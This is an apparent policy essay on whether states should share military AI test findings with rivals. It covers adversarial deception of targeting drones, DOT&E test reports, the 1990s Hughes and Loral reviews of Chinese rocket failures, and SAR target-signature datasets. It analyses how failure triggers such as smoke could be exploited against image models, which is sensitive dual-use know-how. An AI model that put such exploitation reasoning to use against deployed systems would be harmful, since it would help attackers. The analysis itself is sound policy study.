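AI is making it more likely that others will find a software flaw the government keeps secret, because so many people and programs are now searching. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026) reports that the American database of flaws recorded 45,207 between January and late July 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret. A decoy may be safer for now, since outsiders can search public software far more easily than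 a secret military model.

The case for disclosure is also weaker for a decoy than for a software flaw. Americans use much of the same software as their adversaries, and the maker can't repair it for one side only, so disclosing a flaw protects American computers directly. The giver's own drones may well share the weakness its decoy exploits, but the giver can harden them quietly without fixing the rival's. It gains from telling the rival only if the rival's easily fooled drones could endanger it.

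### The same error on both sides

The giver does have reason to fear a drone that can be deceived. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to ‘Trick’* notes that a deceived system may mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy target. An armed group that wanted a war between the two countries could paint a misleading pattern on ten of the giver's border trucks. If the pattern worked as well as the decoy, the original drone would fire on six of them and the hardened drone on two.

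Such an attack would come in peacetime, whereas the decoy is useful only in war. Suppose the giver puts the chance of war within five years at 10 per cent, and believes that a quarter of that risk comes from someone deceiving the rival's drones. If hardening prevented two thirds of those cases, as the fall from 60 to 20 suggests, it would reduce the chance of war to about 8.3 per cent. The giver would have to weigh this reduction against the 40*q* missiles per 100 encounters that its decoys would no longer absorb if war came anyway. Many governments would probably accept the exchange if *q* were 10 per cent, but it would be much harder to defend if *q* were 90 per cent.

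The giver cannot protect the trucks and keep its decoys effective, because the drone makes the same mistake when it takes a truck for a tank as when it takes a decoy for one. Camouflage exploits the opposite mistake, because it makes a tank look like something harmless. The giver could therefore help the rival train only against false tanks, which would make its own decoys ineffective but might leave much of its camouflage effective. It would have to supply finished training pictures and keep the method for producing them secret, since engineers who know how to search for false tanks can use the same search to find hidden ones.

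## Test failures as intelligence about the tested system

The giver could tell the rival about faults that its own testers have already found, rather than teach the rival how to search for faults. A list of the conditions in which a drone fails helps the drone's owner repair it, but it also shows an enemy when the drone will miss his tanks or waste its missiles. Some of these facts are more useful to one than to the other, so the giver has some choice about which to share.

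### Four layers of a finding

A finding about a failure has four layers: the general class of failure, its trigger, its rate, and the fix. Suppose the giver flies its own camera drone, and its testers find the drone overconfident in smoke.

| Layer | What the testers found | What the owner can do with it | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Confidence stays high in unfamiliar scenes | Test the drone in more kinds of scene | Guess that unusual scenes will confuse it, without knowing which |
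| Trigger | It happens when smoke hides the lower half of a vehicle | Forbid firing in such smoke | Create the same condition on purpose |
| Rate | Of 100 vehicles marked as tanks with 80 per cent confidence, 55 are tanks | Decide how urgent the repair is | Work out whether the trick is worth its cost |
| Fix | The training pictures contained almost no smoke; a retrained model will reach all units in nine months | Repair this drone and check others | Learn how long the weakness will last and look for other gaps in the training |

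The trigger, meaning the condition that causes a failure, is usually the most dangerous part of a test result to reveal. An enemy who knows the trigger can use the failure rate to decide whether creating that condition is worthwhile. Suppose a drone marks 100 vehicles as tanks. In clear weather 80 of them would be tanks, but in smoke only 55 would be, so a drone that fires at every mark wastes 25 more missiles in smoke. If smoke lowered the figure only from 80 to 78, the enemy would probably save his smoke for something else. The fix is the part that a rival's engineers could most easily use to improve their own drone.

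The class gives away much less. Suppose testers can combine weather, viewing angle, background and cover into 200 kinds of scene, and the fault appears in 4 of them. If they try the scenes in random order, the average number of tests they need to find the first faulty one is:

(*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of scenes and *K* is the number of faulty ones, so the average is about 40 tests. If knowing the class narrows the search to 40 scenes that were rare in training, and these include all 4 faulty ones, the average falls to about 8. Testers who know the trigger need only one test.

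The rival can run those eight tests on its own drone at any time, but on the giver's drone only if it captures one. Knowing about a class of failure therefore helps the rival repair its own drone more than fool the giver's.

### Whose failure it is

A military that tells a rival what triggers a failure in its own drone certainly exposes a weakness, but the rival's drone becomes safer only if it has the same fault. The disclosure is a poor trade if the chance of a shared fault is 20 per cent, but it may be a good one if the chance is 90 per cent.

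The giver could instead report a failure of a general technique. Its researchers might show, with public models and ordinary photographs, that a common way of training image models leaves them overconfident in smoke. This exposes no particular drone, and the rival can immediately test its own systems for the same failure. If the rival has already read something similar, as it may well have, the warning is harmless but not very useful. The choice of topic can still reveal something about the giver's own systems. If a defence ministry that rarely publishes research sends its rival three papers about smoke, the rival will suspect that the ministry's drones have trouble with it.

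The bargain changes again if both sides use similar models, for instance because both adapted the same public one. Attacks often transfer between such models, so a fault found in one side's drone may also exist in the other's. Sharing the finding is then most likely to prevent accidents, but even a vague warning can expose the giver. The rival's testers can try their own drone, discover the smoke problem and reasonably conclude that the giver's drone has it too. The giver can limit the damage by repairing its own drones first. The secret was never very safe anyway, because the rival could have found the fault in its own tests at any time.

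### What American test reports make public

The United States has published findings about its own weapons for decades. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of new weapons and report the results every year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows how the office divides a finding between public and classified reports. One entry says that the system that distributes encryption keys to American forces could send them over a network until an upgrade broke the connections, but the details are in a classified report. Another says that one component of the Pentagon's digital identity system was not survivable against moderately capable hackers, and also refers to classified reports.

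The public findings on weapons can be just as general. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* quotes the office as saying that a new infrared sensor for Navy fighters has "some problems that limit the effectiveness" of the sensor in air combat, which gives an enemy pilot little to use. The office also reported that only one of three tests of a new anti-radar missile succeeded, but three tests are weak evidence of its reliability. A missile that works 70 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding no more than once in three tests.

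On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of these annual reports, all unclassified. The Pentagon explains in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a military identity card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check.

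The drone example shows why this reasoning is plausible. Suppose an enemy learns from one year's report that the drone struggles in poor visibility, from another that its improved camera is two years late, and from a third that a particular brigade has received the first version. Each fact is of little use alone, but from all three the enemy can infer where smoke is likely to work and for how long. An analyst could always have combined them by hand, but software could do it for hundreds of weapons at once.

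But the restriction probably does little to protect the old reports, since anyone could have copied them while they were public. POGO, an American watchdog group, found that the files still opened from their direct addresses on 17 August and has posted links to all of them. It also argues that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires an unclassified annual report with no distribution controls, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

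The Pentagon has tried to restrict the reports before. It briefly took them offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still gave printed copies to news organisations. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, officials under President Biden tried to label them Controlled Unclassified Information, a category for material that the government restricts although it is not secret. They gave up after public protest. In 2026 officials used the same label to withhold an annual review of the F-35 fighter by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A Pentagon official did not make clear whether future test reports will be public.

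Secrecy can also make a country's own weapons less safe. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes a letter from two members of Congress, who argue that publishing the findings helps "make sure critical deficiencies are fixed". Testers may now never record some faults, which would leave nobody able to share or repair them, though an enemy could still discover them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and that the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list because testing had ended or the Pentagon had cancelled them, but GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

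### Public findings about military AI

Air Force generals have told reporters about some failures of military AI. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program did well with pictures of a single missile taken at a slant. When testers gave it pictures from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident. Simpson blamed the training data.

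He had disclosed the class of failure, its trigger, its rate and its cause, which points to the fix. The disclosure probably did the Air Force little harm, because the program was an experiment that an enemy would not have met in battle. But any developer who read his account could test another program from a new angle the same week.

The figures for Maven, the Pentagon's system for identifying objects in aerial and satellite images, are more sensitive because American forces use it. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, but fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts identified 84 per cent correctly. An enemy can learn from these figures which conditions make a working system fail and how often. But any army would have guessed those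 conditions, and the figures may no longer describe the current version.

The Air Force was more guarded about the failures in a 2025 experiment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI tools produced ten plans for an air attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude called the errors subtle but gave no error rate. His example in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a plan that chooses a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Another air force could use this to check whether its own planning software matches weapons to the weather. An enemy would learn little, because developers built the tools in two weeks for the experiment and Claude expected later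 versions to take such factors into account.

### Sharing later or sharing less

The giver can protect its own drone by delaying a finding, combining it with others, removing the trigger or passing it through a third party, but the rival can still use the repair in battle.

The simplest course is for the giver to repair its own drones before warning the rival. Suppose the fault causes the rival's drones to attack three trucks a month by mistake, and a warning would reduce this to one. A nine-month delay would then lead to 18 more mistaken attacks. After that, the giver can share the trigger and the rate, and the rival can prevent later accidents as well as it could have with an earlier warning. In one case in DOT&E's report, forward units without access to the Pentagon's secret network could not use a medical information system at all, but a new version had solved the problem by the time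 the report came out. DOT&E does not always wait for a repair. In the same report, it tells officials to fix the broken connections for encryption keys.

Waiting to share a failure until it has been repaired works only if the repair is sound. When KataGo's developer trained the Go program to resist one attack, researchers soon beat it with a slight variation. If a retrained drone handles white smoke but not black, revealing that white smoke used to make it fail will lead the rival close to a trigger that still works.

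Reporting test results only as totals can hide which systems have a fault. DOT&E judged only 6 of 12 systems fully survivable in fiscal year 2025, and said that the others fell short mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. From this total alone, other armed forces could learn to test for such weaknesses, but not which American systems have them. In practice the report reveals more, because other parts of it discuss individual systems. The giver might likewise report that 7 of its 12 image models were overconfident in unfamiliar scenes. The rival would learn that the fault was common and deserved attention, but not what triggered it in any particular design or how often it occurred. Without those details, the rival would lose most of the help in fixing the fault. If the giver had only two models and reported that both had failed, the total would no longer hide which models had the fault.

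A report that gives only the class of a failure, and not its trigger, still helps a rival direct its own tests. In the earlier example, knowing the class cut the average search from 40 tests to 8. But a rival may have nothing new to act on if the class is already public, as it has been for confident errors by image models since Simpson described them in 2021.

The strength of this reply depends on how narrow the class is. Saying "the drone is sometimes overconfident" leaves the rival all 200 kinds of scene to try. Saying "the drone is overconfident about partly hidden vehicles" might leave only ten, so the rival would need about two tests to find the trigger, and the giver would nearly have revealed it. The safety value lost also depends on the rival. A well-equipped team loses a few days on the extra tests, but a team without a test range or labelled pictures may never run them. That team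 would lose almost all the safety value, and its drones may well need the help most.

A trusted third party could preserve more of the safety value. Suppose a neutral laboratory receives ten triggers from the giver and mixes them with 90 from public research and other countries. It tests the rival's drone on all 100 and tells the rival only which ones made its drone fail. If there are 12, and 3 of them came from the giver, the rival can work on all 12, but the chance that any given one came from the giver is only one in four. For faults that the two drones share, this preserves almost all the safety value, apart from the delay while the laboratory runs its tests. Finding a laboratory that both sides trust would be difficult. The rival would have to let it test a military drone, and the giver would have to trust it with a list of its own drone's weaknesses. Holding that list would make the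 laboratory an attractive target for spies.

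## Failure diagnosis given to a rival: the Chinese rocket reviews of 1995 and 1996

The giver's engineers could also examine the rival's drone after it fails and help work out why. The rival would learn what to repair, though the giver need not expose any fault in its own drones. American satellite makers gave China this kind of help in the 1990s, after Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed.

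Rockets that carry satellites have much in common with missiles that carry warheads. In *China*, a report for the US Congress, Kan (2001) explains that China derived its first Long March rockets from ballistic missiles and continued to develop the two in parallel. American export licences therefore let companies send satellites to China for launch but barred them from helping to improve the rockets.

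The companies and their insurers wanted the rockets to improve. Chinese launches were cheap, and the satellite makers had more satellites waiting to be launched. By 1996 insurers had paid almost $500 million in claims for Chinese launch failures, and they refused to cover the next launch until outsiders had reviewed China's explanation of the latest failure.

### The nose fairing

On 26 January 1995 a Long March 2E exploded about 50 seconds after lift-off and destroyed Apstar 2, a satellite built by Hughes Space and Communications. Hughes had lost another satellite on the same type of rocket in 1992, at almost the same point in the flight and also in strong winter winds. Hughes believed the wind had torn open the fairing, the shell at the rocket's nose that protects the satellite, because the fairing's rivets or nose dome were too weak. Chinese engineers thought the wind had made the satellite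 and the rocket shake together until the satellite broke. In July 1995 the two sides issued a joint statement that listed both causes and promised to eliminate both.

Much of the dispute was about flight loads, the forces that act on a rocket and its satellite on the way up. Engineers estimate these with a coupled loads analysis:

1. The satellite's maker builds a mathematical model of how the satellite bends and vibrates.
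2. The rocket's maker does the same for the rocket.
3. Engineers join the two models, because each body changes how the other vibrates.
4. They apply the forces of the engines, the wind and the turbulent air near the speed of sound, and calculate the stress on each part.

If engineers underestimate the forces in the last step, a fairing can be strong enough on paper and still break in flight. Hughes believed the Chinese had not allowed properly for turbulence. Some Hughes engineers spent long periods in Beijing, working through the models and calculations with their Chinese colleagues.

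A House Select Committee later investigated. Its Cox Report, which also led to the end of the nuclear laboratory exchanges, describes how Hughes got permission to hand over its findings. A Commerce Department official approved them because he assumed the fairing was part of the satellite. It is part of the rocket, so the decision belonged to the State Department. In July 1995 a CIA analyst asked a Hughes engineer whether the information might improve Chinese rockets, and the engineer said that was the intention.

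### The guidance unit

On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over as it left the launch pad, flew roughly level and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. The crash destroyed a nearby village and Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. China reported six deaths, but other estimates are around 100.

Chinese engineers soon traced the failure to the guidance unit. It contains a platform that keeps its direction while the rocket turns around it, giving the rocket a fixed reference for which way is up. The platform sits inside several nested frames, which small motors turn. In March the engineers listed four possible faults, including a broken wire in the inner frame and an open circuit in another frame, the follow-up frame. By mid-April they had settled on the inner frame, where they thought a wire had repeatedly lost and regained contact.

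To satisfy the insurers, China's launch company asked a senior Loral engineer, Wah Lim, to chair an independent review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies, who met the Chinese investigators in California and Beijing in late April and on 1 May. The reviewers found two weaknesses in the Chinese explanation. China's tests had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and a sensor on the follow-up frame had given a flat reading when the reading should have oscillated. The Chinese investigators had dismissed the flat reading as bad data.

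The reviewers suggested that a single break with no reconnection would be a simpler explanation, and that the break might be outside the inner frame. They advised China to account for the whole flight, first by calculation and then by a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which a real component runs on a test stand while a computer simulates the rest of the rocket.

Loral faxed a draft of the review to China on 7 May and the final version on 10 May, without a licence for the work. Documents that China presented later show that it began testing the follow-up frame around 20 May. In September it announced that the circuit driving this frame had failed. Joints between gold and aluminium inside an amplifier had deteriorated.

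### Data, criticism and method

The two reviews passed on rather different things.

| | Apstar 2 | Intelsat 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Details of the satellite's design and inspection, to show that it was sound; comparisons with loads on American and European rockets | Little American data; China described its own guidance unit |
| Criticism of China's analysis | It neglected turbulence, misread flight data and missed weaknesses in the fairing | It explained only a third of the flight, dismissed a strange reading and ruled out other faults too soon |
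| Method | Working through loads analysis together; eliminating causes step by step; vibration tests of the satellite and rocket joined together | Explaining the whole flight, then simulating it with real hardware; stricter quality control and tougher tests of components |

The State Department concluded that the Apstar 2 review had given China more detailed help, and it called that review a tutorial. In 1996 the Chinese did much of the teaching. The reviewers had to learn how the Chinese guidance unit worked, and a Hughes scientist also used the word "tutorial" to describe an afternoon when Chinese engineers explained their rocket. A state that reviews a rival's failed weapon can therefore expect to learn something about it.

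Criticism can be useful to a rival even when it contains no technical secret. A reviewer who asks why the follow-up frame's reading was flat has told the Chinese engineers where to look. A Loral export official, however, had told the reviewers that they needed no licence to ask questions or to accept or reject China's conclusions. Such responses resemble the "negative guidance" that American nuclear scientists gave France. Loral apparently understood the danger, because earlier that month it had proposed a stricter rule for two other launches, that its staff would neither comment on a failure analysis nor ask questions.

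The State Department has long held that a company can provide a controlled service to a foreign military programme even if it uses only public information. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, questions the point of this policy. The reviews suggest a reason for it. Hughes drew on a public NASA guideline that classified the fairing's shape as unstable and recommended wind tunnel tests. China could have read the guideline at any time, but an experienced engineer can help by identifying which of thousands of public documents explains the accident.

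### China's rebuttal

*Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, a 1999 Chinese reply to the Cox Report, maintains that China's engineers found the cause of the 1996 crash independently. By its account, they decided on 9 April to simulate a failure of the follow-up frame, began writing the test instructions on 16 April and needed a month to prepare the equipment. It says they told the reviewers little about this because they were submitting only results that tests had confirmed.

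This is possible, and China had listed the follow-up frame among its suspects before the review began. But it is hard to reconcile with the chart that Chinese investigators showed the reviewers in Beijing, which eliminated every cause except the inner frame. China is also the only source for the April dates. A team of American agencies that examined the case in 1998 concluded only that China may have found the true cause sooner because of the review, which seems about right. The reviewers brought back a possibility that China had ruled out, and Chinese engineers then did the tests and found the bad joints. The Cox Report overstates the reviewers' findings when it says that they had identified this very problem, since they never traced the fault to the amplifier.

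The rebuttal also calls the bad joints a "low-level problem" unrelated to the rocket's design, but that doesn't make the diagnosis less valuable, because a simple fault can destroy a rocket as surely as a subtle one. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that an American Titan launch failed that April because programmers had misplaced a decimal point. *Air Force releases space launch review results* (Getsy, 1999) summarises an official review that blamed engineering and workmanship for several Titan IV failures. Simple faults are also often easier to repair. Once China knew about the joints, it discarded every remaining amplifier from the same batch.

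The rebuttal is stronger on the loads analysis. It says that a Chinese journal had explained in 1980 how to reduce a satellite to the kind of model the analysis needs, and that a Chinese textbook covered the method a few years later. So China already knew a lot about the method as written down. Alexander Flax, the Select Committee's technical adviser, thought the benefit was the chance to gain experience by working beside the Hughes engineers, because using these methods successfully is as much an art learned by experience as a science.

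### A missile that works

American agencies disagreed about how much the Hughes review had helped China's missiles, but according to the Select Committee, they agreed that any gain would be in reliability rather than range or accuracy.

The distinction is partly reassuring. Range determines which countries a missile can reach, and accuracy determines whether it can destroy a small, protected target such as a missile silo. Making a missile more reliable therefore threatens no new country and no new kind of target. But this is less reassuring to a state whose cities are already within range. If a rival has 20 missiles and 70 per cent would work, it can expect 14 working missiles. If better diagnosis raises the rate to 90 per cent, it can expect 18. It would have needed about 26 missiles to expect 18 working ones at the old rate, so the help is equivalent to roughly six extra missiles.

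Neighbours should also welcome reliability, because a missile that works is less likely to hit a village by accident. The 1996 review included advice on safety around the launch site, and Loral's president said he had let Lim take part because of such concerns. This advice was almost fully separable from capability knowledge, since a state can learn to move people out of a rocket's path without learning anything about guidance.

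It is less clear that the repairs themselves would have helped Chinese missiles. None of China's deployed missiles used a fairing, although future multiple-warhead or submarine-launched missiles might. The American agencies' joint team thought the Long March 3B's guidance unit was an unlikely choice for a future intercontinental missile, while the Cox Report judged that China could adapt it. The team worried most that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure and could apply the same process to its missiles.

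Nobody has measured the resulting harm, which the State Department said in 1998 was hard to quantify. Kan cites press reports that a classified Defense Department study found damage to national security. Kan also reports that the Defense Department later concluded that the Hughes review had probably not changed the strategic military balance. Lamb writes that none of the government's investigations of the 1996 review concluded that it had actually caused harm.

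According to Lamb, American officials later fined the companies tens of millions of dollars for unlicensed help. In March 1999, Congress moved commercial satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department. Lamb thinks this change hurt the American space industry without much benefit to security.

### The launch record

If the reviews made Chinese rockets more reliable, later launches should have failed less often. Kan reports more than 20 consecutive successes from October 1996. The Chinese rebuttal counts 51 successes in 57 Long March launches up to May 1999, or 89.5 per cent. At that rate, 20 successes in a row would happen by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The rate before the run was presumably lower, because the 57 launches include part of the run. If it was 80 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. So the rockets probably did improve,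 even allowing for the bias of starting the count just after a failure, where some run of successes is to be expected.

Some of the successes were Long March 2C launches. That rocket had never failed, according to the rebuttal, so its successes owed little to either review. The rebuttal attributes the improvement to China's own reliability methods and strict quality system, built up over 40 years. But that system was already in place during the failures, so it can't by itself explain why they stopped.

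New measures are a better explanation. In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions for the Long March 3B. They covered everything the reviewers had recommended, while a list from before the review was much shorter. Loral denied that any of the 44 resulted from its work. The overlap doesn't show whether the review led to these actions, because most engineers would call for stricter quality control after such a crash, and China's engineers had already begun to do so. China also had a strong reason to improve, since it could not launch commercial satellites without insurance.

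The evidence on the fairing is more direct but very thin. After Apstar 2, China strengthened the Long March 2E's fairing, improved its loads analysis and set a stricter wind limit for launches, all of which Hughes had called for. The rocket then flew successfully in November and December 1995, although Lamb notes that the first flight was rough enough to damage its satellite. It had succeeded in three of its five earlier launches, and at that rate it had a 36 per cent chance of two successes in a row without any improvement. It is also impossible to tell from these two flights whether the stronger fairing or the wind limit made the difference.

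### Reviewing a rival's drone

Suppose the rival's drone mistakenly attacks three trucks near the border, and its engineers blame dirt on the lens. Reviewers from the assisting country point out that the drone made the same mistake after rain had cleaned the lens, and ask why its confidence rose whenever a truck was in shadow. The reviewers have given the engineers information that could help them fix the drone, even though they shared no data, code or details of their own country's drones.

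The reviewers have also shown the rival's engineers how to check an explanation against the whole record and look for measurements that don't fit. Learning this method may help the rival more than learning the cause of one failure. If the review finds one fault three months early, the rival saves three months, but if it also teaches the engineers to find each later fault a month sooner, they save another ten months over the next ten faults, some of them in other weapons.

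This bargain is different for a learned model, because a single diagnosis is likely to bring a less complete repair than it would for a rocket. China could throw out a bad batch of amplifiers and be fairly sure that it had removed the fault. The drone's mistake is not confined to a part that can be replaced, and retraining the model on shaded trucks may leave a similar weakness, as retraining did with KataGo.

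The rival also needs less outside help, because an image model is far cheaper to test than a rocket or a nuclear weapon. If the drone recorded its camera images, engineers can run the model on a thousand altered versions of the same image, with the shadow removed, the angle changed or the truck repainted. The Chinese investigators had only 22 seconds of flight data and some wreckage.

The distinction American officials drew between reliability and accuracy also mostly disappears in military AI. Better joints in an amplifier make a rocket less likely to fail without improving its aim, but an image model that mistakes a truck for a tank has failed because it was inaccurate.

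A joint inquiry could avoid much of this by not examining the model. It could establish where the drone was, what orders it had, whether an operator approved the strike and whether the drone crossed a boundary set for it. The answers would help the government that was hit decide whether the strike was accidental or deliberate, but the rival's engineers would still have to work out for themselves why the model detected a tank.

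## Test data, target signatures and simulators as training material

A rival's engineers need test materials to find their drone's faults without foreign reviewers. Another state could give them labelled pictures, a simulator, or a program that scores the drone's answers, without mentioning any particular failure. But the engineers could also use these materials to train the drone's next version, often with very little extra work.

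### How a test becomes training

A test picture comes with a label that gives the correct answer. Testing and training both begin by using it in the same way:

1. The software runs the model on the picture and records its answer.
2. It compares the answer with the label.
3. In a test, it adds the result to a running count. In training, it adjusts the model's parameters so that the correct answer becomes more likely.

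Only the last step differs, and any team that can build an image model already has software for it.

A simulator supplies its own labels, because whoever sets up a scene decides where each vehicle is. If the simulator also scores the drone's actions, it can serve as a reinforcement learning environment. The software flies the simulated drone down a road, scores the flight, makes high-scoring actions more likely, and repeats this thousands of times.

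An automatic grader does the same job for work with no single correct answer, such as a written summary of a battle. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback, it used a second model as this kind of grader. OpenAI used the grader's scores as the reward, but could have used them only to evaluate finished models.

The rival can reverse the purpose of the giver's simulator by changing one number in its scoring. Suppose the simulator awards 1 point for each tank attacked and deducts 5 for each truck. On the border road, the drone attacks 18 tanks and 12 trucks under the original threshold, scoring −42, and 16 tanks and 2 trucks under the strict threshold, scoring 6. Training on these scores would push the drone towards restraint. If the rival cuts the deduction to 0.1, the original threshold scores 16.8 and the strict one 15.8, so training would favour the original. The two thresholds tie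 at a deduction of 0.2, and any smaller deduction favours the original.

### From empty code to a working grader

An empty harness is the least reusable part of an evaluation. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness for language models, has separate components for datasets of questions, solvers that set out how the model should go about answering them, and scorers that mark the answers. Without these, a reader of the code learns little more than that someone plans to ask a model questions and record the answers. A rival can already download Inspect, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations that the Institute offers. A harness for the drone would have to feed in pictures instead of questions, which takes only routine programming.

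Test harness code is riskier to share if the giver leaves sensitive details in it. Bucknall and colleagues warn about elicitation techniques, which testers use to get the best performance out of a model. One such technique, telling a language model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judges that on one programming benchmark the software around a model affects the score as much as the model's own ability. A military harness might also include the picture format and frame rate of the giver's own camera.

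A metric is slightly more useful to a rival. The formula for the share of trucks mistaken for tanks is not secret, but the metric gives engineers a target. Bucknall and colleagues note that a quantitative test of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build it, and that a challenging evaluation tends to attract effort. They add that attracting effort could be useful when the evaluation is about safety. For example, if a ministry starts reporting every month how many trucks are mistaken for tanks, the number of these errors will probably fall.

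A task description, such as "mark every tank in pictures taken through smoke from 500 metres", shows the rival which ability to test, but the rival still has to find the pictures. A scenario is more detailed and might describe eight trucks and two tanks passing a burning village at dusk, with the drone approaching from the west. The rival can rebuild this in its own simulator and produce thousands of training pictures from it. Scenarios may also reveal how the side sharing them expects to fight.

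Labelled data save the rival the work of collecting and labelling its own, so they help most when the rival couldn't have collected them itself. Radar images of the sharing state's newest tank, which the rival can't easily collect, are therefore more useful to it than photographs of trucks, which it can take on any road.

A grader can be more useful than data because it can score any number of new answers, whereas a model gains less and less from seeing the same 5,000 pictures again. For the drone, a grader that labelled new pictures correctly would itself be a target recogniser, and the rival could install it directly if it ran fast enough. Other graders are nearly harmless. For example, one that checks whether a strike report names the operator who approved the attack could only be used to train software to write more complete reports.

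Test results are hard to place in this order. A table of scores contains almost nothing to train on, though it may show which training methods worked. Sharing it is dangerous mainly because it exposes the weaknesses of the tested system.

### Why target signatures are costly

A target signature is the way a vehicle, ship or aircraft appears to a particular sensor. A tank's infrared signature depends on how recently its engine ran and how much the sun has warmed its armour. A submarine's sonar signature depends on its machinery and speed. Armed forces collect signatures in libraries so that software can compare sensor readings with known examples.

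The best public evidence on how useful target signatures are comes from synthetic aperture radar, in which an aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses as it moves and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. The method works at night and through cloud, and metal structures stand out. But a vehicle looks very different depending on the viewing angle, and turning the turret or adding a fuel drum also changes the picture.

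In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated each vehicle at every half degree of a full circle and from three heights, producing 2,160 images per vehicle. Also covering ten turret positions, nine kinds of ground, and the vehicle with and without fuel drums would take 388,800 images of a single vehicle, which would be too expensive to measure from an aircraft.

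Another obstacle besides money is that the vehicles themselves may not be available in defence work, as *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) points out. An army that wants to recognise an enemy's tank has to capture, buy or borrow one, or measure it from a distance without knowing exactly what it is measuring.

The main public dataset, MSTAR, contains airborne radar images of military vehicles, most of them Soviet designs. Researchers usually work with ten vehicle types. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article by the makers of a related collection, calls collecting and labelling such data "prohibitively expensive". It suggests that cost is probably a key reason why the field's best research dataset was already more than 20 years old. SAMPLE pairs measured images with simulated ones of the same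 vehicles. Its makers have released part of it publicly but restrict the full set to employees and contractors of the American government.

Countries keep target signatures secret because signatures of their own tanks would help an enemy's weapons find them. A library of foreign tank signatures would also reveal which tanks a country can recognise, and perhaps which ones it has obtained.

### What measured radar images are worth

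A model's performance without measured signatures is one measure of their value. The SAMPLE article reports that models trained on measured MSTAR images classified others taken from a similar height with almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell dramatically when the models trained only on simulated images.

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) closed much of this gap with better training methods. Its best single models reached about 91 per cent on SAMPLE's measured images after training entirely on simulated ones. But SAMPLE's makers had matched their 3D models to photographs of the same vehicles shown in the measured images, down to small hatches and pieces of equipment, and a rival would rarely know an enemy's vehicles so well.

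Camus and colleagues tried the same methods in 2022 with 3D models from the internet. The bulldozer model was 25 centimetres too wide, and some of the turrets pointed the wrong way. The method that had reached 91 per cent accuracy now reached only 20 per cent. Randomly shifting the training images, so that the vehicle was not always in the centre, raised accuracy to 31 per cent. They then varied the simulated conditions much more widely and added adversarial training, the technique for resisting deception, which raised accuracy to 75 per cent.

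| Training images | 3D models | Measured test images | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | None | MSTAR | Nearly 100 |
| Simulated, best 2021 method | Matched to the actual vehicles | SAMPLE | 91 |
| Simulated, same method with random shifts | From the internet | MSTAR | 31 |
| Simulated, 2022 method | From the internet | MSTAR | 75 |
| Simulated, two simulators, 2025 | From the internet | MSTAR | 88 |
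| Simulated, one fast simulator, 2026 | From the internet | MSTAR | 87 |

The 2025 result comes from *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025). Used alone, one simulator gave 81 per cent and the other 86, so the choice of simulator mattered a good deal. For the 2026 result, the team produced 648,000 images in less than four hours on a single consumer graphics card, and training a model took a few hours. A set of 21,600 images took about seven minutes to produce and gave about 86 per cent. The French defence ministry paid for both studies.

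On these figures, measured training images added about 25 percentage points of accuracy in 2022 and about 12 in 2025. Even the smaller gain is probably an overestimate, because the same vehicles stand in the same places in MSTAR's training and test images, so a model trained on measured images may partly be recognising the ground. Some of the remaining mistakes also matter little in battle. The 2025 models mistook 20 per cent of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, and accuracy rises to 92 per cent if the two count as one class.

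A giver's own signatures may be worth more than 12 points, because the internet has plenty of 3D models of old Soviet vehicles but may have no accurate one of the giver's newest tank.

Measured images are also valuable for checking models. In 2022, Camus and colleagues saw no problems while training the models that later scored 20 per cent, and without measured images to test them on, they could not have known that the models were nearly useless. The 2025 study concludes that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating a model than for training the model.

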